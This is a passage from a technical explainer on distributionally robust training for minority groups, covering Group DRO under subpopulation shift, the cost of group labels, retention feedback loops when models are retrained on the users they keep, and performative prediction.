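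The published figures come from different experimental settings, so small gaps mean little. On Waterbirds, ProME scored 93.1% and deep feature reweighting 92.9%. Most of ProME's lead comes from CivilComments, where it scored 78.7% and deep feature reweighting 70.1%. In matched runs on Waterbirds, four versions of ProME's first stage differed by up to 12.2 points before the last layer was refitted and by only 1.25 points afterwards. A modest amount of group-labelled data for refitting may therefore matter more than how well a method infers the groups.

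### When a group changes between training and use

Group DRO assumes that the training examples represent each group well. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests what happens when they do not. In its altered Waterbirds data, waterbirds on land backgrounds are all waterfowl, such as mallards, in training and all seabirds, such as gulls, in testing. In its altered CelebA data, no blond men wear glasses in training, and all of them do in testing.

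The proposed method combines free group weights with uncertainty inside each group. Before each update, it moves an example's internal features a short distance in the direction that raises the loss. The largest allowed distance is proportional to 1/√n_g, where n_g is the group's size, so small groups get more protection. The method uses a Wasserstein ball, which limits how far examples can move, because a chi-squared ball could only reweight the waterfowl already in the group and could not produce a seabird.

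| Test data | Group DRO, worst group | Hierarchical method, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, original | 90.6% | 90.8% |
| Waterbirds, shifted | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| CelebA, original | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| CelebA, shifted | 59.8% | 72.1% |

Group DRO lost almost 30 points under the CelebA shift, and the hierarchical method recovered about 12 of them. The hierarchical method's average accuracy on the shifted data was 91.3%, about one point below Group DRO's. The size of the gain is uncertain because the results are averages of only three runs and the original CelebA test set has just 180 blond men, few of them with glasses.

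Accuracy on Waterbirds appears to improve under the shift because the original data label three landbird species as waterbirds. With those labels corrected, Group DRO reached 94.1% without the shift and the hierarchical method reached 95.1%. The group weights were still essential, because a Wasserstein method without them had much lower worst-group accuracy at every radius tested on both shifted datasets.

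### The cost of group labels

Labelling groups can take a lot of work. For CivilComments, someone has to mark every identity that each comment mentions. Labelling only the validation data takes less, and JTT kept its accuracy on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation images, but halving that number lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.9% to 76.0%. Standard Group DRO also cannot use the 16 CivilComments groups directly because they overlap, so the comparison above used a version trained on four broader groups.

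People may also be unwilling to say which group they belong to. Randomised response, the coin-flip survey described earlier, protects their privacy but makes the labels much less useful for training. Each answer is correct with probability 3/4, so if 5% of people belong to the minority, only about 14% of those recorded as members belong to it. Putting all the weight on the recorded group would raise the minority's share of the weight only from 5% to about 14%.

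Labels also don't help a group that nobody recorded. Suppose the Gaussian data came with labels for an attribute unrelated to A and B, so that B made up 5% of every recorded group. All the recorded groups would have the same risk, and Group DRO would put the boundary at 1.98, where ERM does. To find such gaps, Słowik and Bottou suggest a trial deployment in which developers look for a pattern in the worst errors, add any group they have missed and train again.

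## What happens to the minority when the model is retrained on the users it keeps?

If people leave a service that makes too many mistakes for them, ordinary training (ERM) can shrink a minority's share of the users with each round of retraining. In simulations, chi-squared robust training (DRO) often prevents this, although it can make retraining unstable. The evidence so far comes from theory, simulated users and one set of survey answers.

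### How the loop works

Hashimoto and colleagues model a service that retrains in rounds. Write λ_k for the expected number of users from group k, b_k for the newcomers who join that group each round, and ν(R_k) for the fraction of users who stay when the group's risk is R_k. Retention ν falls as risk rises, and the update is

next λ_k = λ_k ν(R_k) + b_k.

The next model trains on the users who stayed and the newcomers, so a group that loses users has less influence on the next decision boundary.

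If a group's risk stays constant, its size settles at b_k/(1 − ν(R_k)) users, where departures equal arrivals. Suppose retention equals accuracy and each of two groups gets 1,000 newcomers a round. The group with 5% error settles at 20,000 users and the group with 25% error at 4,000. The second group makes up 17% of users, although it supplies half of the newcomers.

In the two-group Gaussian example, ERM makes roughly equal numbers of mistakes on the two groups, so both lose about the same number of users each round. Suppose group A gains 950 newcomers a round and group B gains 50. As B's error approaches its maximum of 41%, B settles at about 120 users, losing the same 50 a round that it gains. A also loses only about 50 a round, so it keeps growing and B's share tends to zero. With a boundary fixed at the midpoint, B would settle at about 200 users and A would stop growing at about 3,800,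 which would keep B's share at 5%.

### When an equal start is unstable

A group can end up worse off even if all the groups start with the same size and risk. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that ERM makes this balance unstable if retraining shifts risk between the groups too strongly in response to small changes in their shares. The threshold is the number of groups times the fraction of users who leave each round, divided by the rate at which retention falls as risk rises.

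In their simplest example, half of the people have the value −1 and half have 1. The model estimates a single number θ with squared loss, and retention is e^(−R). At θ = 0, each group has a loss of 1 and keeps about 37% of its users. The strength of the shift is 4, which is above the threshold of 2(e − 1), or about 3.4, so the balance is unstable.

If the group at 1 has a slightly larger share, (1 + δ)/2, ERM moves θ to δ. That group's loss falls to about 1 − 2δ, and the other group's loss rises to about 1 + 2δ. After one round of departures and arrivals, the imbalance is 3/e times as large, an increase of about 10%. Newcomers keep arriving, so the smaller group never disappears, but its share tends to zero.

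Chi-squared DRO keeps θ at 0 as long as the chi-squared ball contains a reweighting that gives the groups equal weight. Both groups then keep the same fraction of their users, and the imbalance shrinks by 63% a round. At radius r = 1, the ball contains such a reweighting as long as the smaller group has at least 15% of the users.

With absolute loss, ERM jumps to the larger group's value as soon as the shares differ, so no retention function can make the balance stable. Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a similar problem with three groups. One group dominated in every stable outcome under ERM, while the only stable outcome under robust training had three equal groups.

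### A simulated classifier

Their classification example starts with two groups of 1,000 users, and each group gains 1,000 new users per round. One linear boundary is accurate for both groups, but the best boundary for either group alone classifies only 50% of the other correctly. In each round, they fitted a logistic regression and removed users from each group in proportion to its error rate.

Under ordinary training (ERM), small random differences between the groups grew. In most runs, one group shrank into a minority and its accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. Robust training held accuracy near 80%. In tests with different group shares, robust training still classified about 75% of the minority correctly when its share was 1%.

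The 1% result is encouraging because the loss cut-off, η = 0.95, was chosen for a minority share of 20%. But the set-up favoured robust training in two ways. One boundary could suit both groups, and the length of the weight vector was fixed at 1, so training could not flatten the scores to lower large losses, which it did in the Gaussian example.

### A floor under the group's share

Hashimoto and colleagues prove that a group's share stays above a chosen floor α_min if its risk is low enough in every round. Let β be the group's share of newcomers and ν_max an upper limit on every group's retention. The group's own retention must then be at least

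1 − (1 − ν_max) β/α_min.

The group must also start above the floor and make up more than a fraction α_min of the newcomers. The total number of users must not exceed the number of newcomers per round divided by 1 − ν_max.

For example, suppose a group supplies 20% of newcomers, the floor is 10% and no group keeps more than 90% of its users. The group must then keep at least 80% of its users, so if retention equals accuracy, its error can be at most 20%. Because the robust risk bounds the group's risk, a robust risk of at most 0.2 in every round is enough.

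The authors acknowledge that this condition is hard to verify in practice, since a service rarely knows the retention function or the newcomers' groups. It is also very strict. At r = 9, the tight radius for a 10% group, the robust 0-1 risk is below 0.2 only if the overall error rate is below about 0.4%. Simple counting gives a better guarantee, because if the overall error rate is at most 2%, a 10% group's error cannot exceed 20%.

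### The autocomplete study

Hashimoto and colleagues also collected answers from people. They trained ten simple autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English. The share of African-American English was 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90%, and they trained one system with ERM and one with DRO on each mix.

In 1,000 paid online tasks, participants retyped ten tweets in one dialect with the help of one system. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the system's suggestions for their own writing.

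The researchers fitted curves to the survey answers to estimate satisfaction and retention for every mix of dialects, then simulated the rounds with the update above. Nobody used a system over several rounds, because they considered a live experiment too expensive.

In these simulations, robust training raised median minority satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and minority retention from 0.7 to 0.85. The majority's figures fell slightly. The gain in retention compounds, so with constant arrivals, a group that keeps 85% of its users settles at twice the size of one that keeps 70%.

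These retention estimates are uncertain because each combination of dialect and system had only 50 respondents. An estimate of 0.7, for example, has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The researchers also assigned dialects to participants instead of recruiting speakers of each, so the answers may not reflect how real speakers would react. Comments suggested that participants valued help with slang more than help with common words, so some of the gain may come from a mismatch between the training loss and what people liked.

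Records from a music service fit the assumption that poorly served users leave more often. In *Stay or Stray*, Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed about 410 million interactions and counted users as lost after 30 days without activity. The service lost about half of the listeners who mostly chose less popular music and a quarter of those who mostly chose popular music. The two groups may differ in other ways, so this does not prove that poor recommendations drove people away.

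In their theoretical model, which uses ordinary training, the niche group starts to leave once the majority's share passes a threshold. In one simulated example the threshold was 35%, so even groups of equal size did not both stay. Making the error rates more equal reduced the problem in their experiments, but they did not test chi-squared DRO.

### When people adjust their features

People may also stay and change their behaviour to get a better decision. *Performative prediction* is the general name for problems where deploying a model changes the data it later receives.

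The 80/20 retraining simulation by Peet-Pare and colleagues included such a response. In each round, people shifted five of their ten features in proportion to the model's weights on them, and ε set the size of the shift. The table gives accuracy after 30 rounds, and its first row repeats the earlier result.

| Strength of response ε | ERM, majority | ERM, minority | DRO, majority | DRO, minority |
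|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 54.0% | 68.7% | 67.0% |
| 0.25 | 89.6% | 54.0% | 71.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.5 | 89.8% | 54.0% | 73.8% | 66.0% |

ERM's results barely depend on ε because everyone shifts by the same amount, and retraining can cancel a common shift by changing the threshold. A calculation that ignores the shift gives almost the same result, in which a boundary that classifies 89.8% of the majority correctly would do so for 54.1% of the minority. The experiment therefore mostly repeats the trade-off from a single round of training. It also keeps the group shares fixed, so it does not test whether robust training stops a minority from leaving.

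The five-point rise in majority accuracy under DRO is harder to interpret. Accuracy became fairly steady, but the parameters fully settled only for DRO at ε = 0.01. At ε = 10, the parameters didn't settle under either method.

Feedback matters more if one group can adjust more easily than the other. In an example from *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024), 70% of people can raise their scores much more than the rest can. Retraining for accuracy raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.625. This classifies the larger group perfectly but misclassifies 12% of the smaller group, where most scores have hardly changed.

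### When robust retraining diverges

Robust training can be unstable in settings where ordinary training (ERM) is stable. Peet-Pare and colleagues show this with a model that estimates a single number θ. After each round, the mean of the 80% majority becomes θ/2 and the mean of the 20% minority becomes 2θ.

ERM returns the overall mean, 0.8 × θ/2 + 0.2 × 2θ = 0.8θ, so the estimate shrinks by 20% a round and approaches zero. Robust training returns roughly the midpoint of the two group means, 1.25θ, so the estimate grows by about 25% a round without limit. It grows because robust training gives extra weight to the minority, the group that overreacts to the model. If the groups swap sizes, ERM diverges faster than robust training, multiplying the estimate by 1.7 each round instead of about 1.25.

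Peet-Pare and colleagues prove that repeated robust training converges if the robust objective is smooth and strongly convex and if the worst-case distribution changes only slightly when the model does. *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (2024) calls the smoothness and sensitivity assumptions "unrealistic". The two-point mean example supports this criticism. Its robust risk has a kink at θ = 0, the estimate that treats both groups equally, so the gradient that the theorem requires does not exist there.

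Jin and colleagues also point out that repeated chi-squared DRO has no general convergence guarantee. In their example, the groups have values of 1 and −1, their shares depend on the last estimate, and the estimate oscillates between 0.2 and −0.2 at r = 1/6. The oscillation occurs because their calculation holds the previous model's worst-case weights fixed while refitting. Minimising the robust risk exactly gives an estimate of 0 in the first round and every later round, because the ball contains equal weights.

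One of their alternatives needs no group labels and adds c times the mean squared loss to the average loss. For non-negative losses, this is equivalent to chi-squared training with a fixed cut-off of η = −1/(2c), since

(ℓ − η)² = ℓ² + ℓ/c + a constant.

They prove that retraining with this penalty converges for smooth, strongly convex losses if the data respond weakly enough to the model. The stronger the penalty, the weaker this response must be. For example, if the loss has equal smoothness and convexity constants and a maximum of 1, setting c = 1 lowers the allowed sensitivity from 1/2 to 1/4. In their simulations, the penalty reduced the gaps in loss and group size.

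More recent convergence results cover other kinds of ball. Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, prove convergence for a penalised Wasserstein method under similar regularity conditions and test it on simulated credit scoring. Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, instead use robustness to protect against a wrong model of how people will respond.

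### Who benefits after people respond

The cost of helping a disadvantaged group can change once the population responds to the policy. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study a lender that uses a separate threshold for each known group. Each loan changes the borrower's credit score, and the lender then applies its policy to the changed population. One of their objectives protects the worst-off group, as chi-squared DRO does, but they do not use that method.

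With that objective, putting more weight on fairness can eventually benefit the lender too. This happens if accepting disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point leaves them in a state that costs the lender less than the state they would be in after a rejection. On credit-score data, with costs only for accepted applicants, policies that put little weight on fairness did worse than fairer ones after borrowers' scores had changed.

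When the lender's loss depends on prediction accuracy, it can fall because applicants have become less qualified and are easier to reject correctly. In a retraining experiment that records only accuracy, this would look like an improvement, even though the applicants are no better off.
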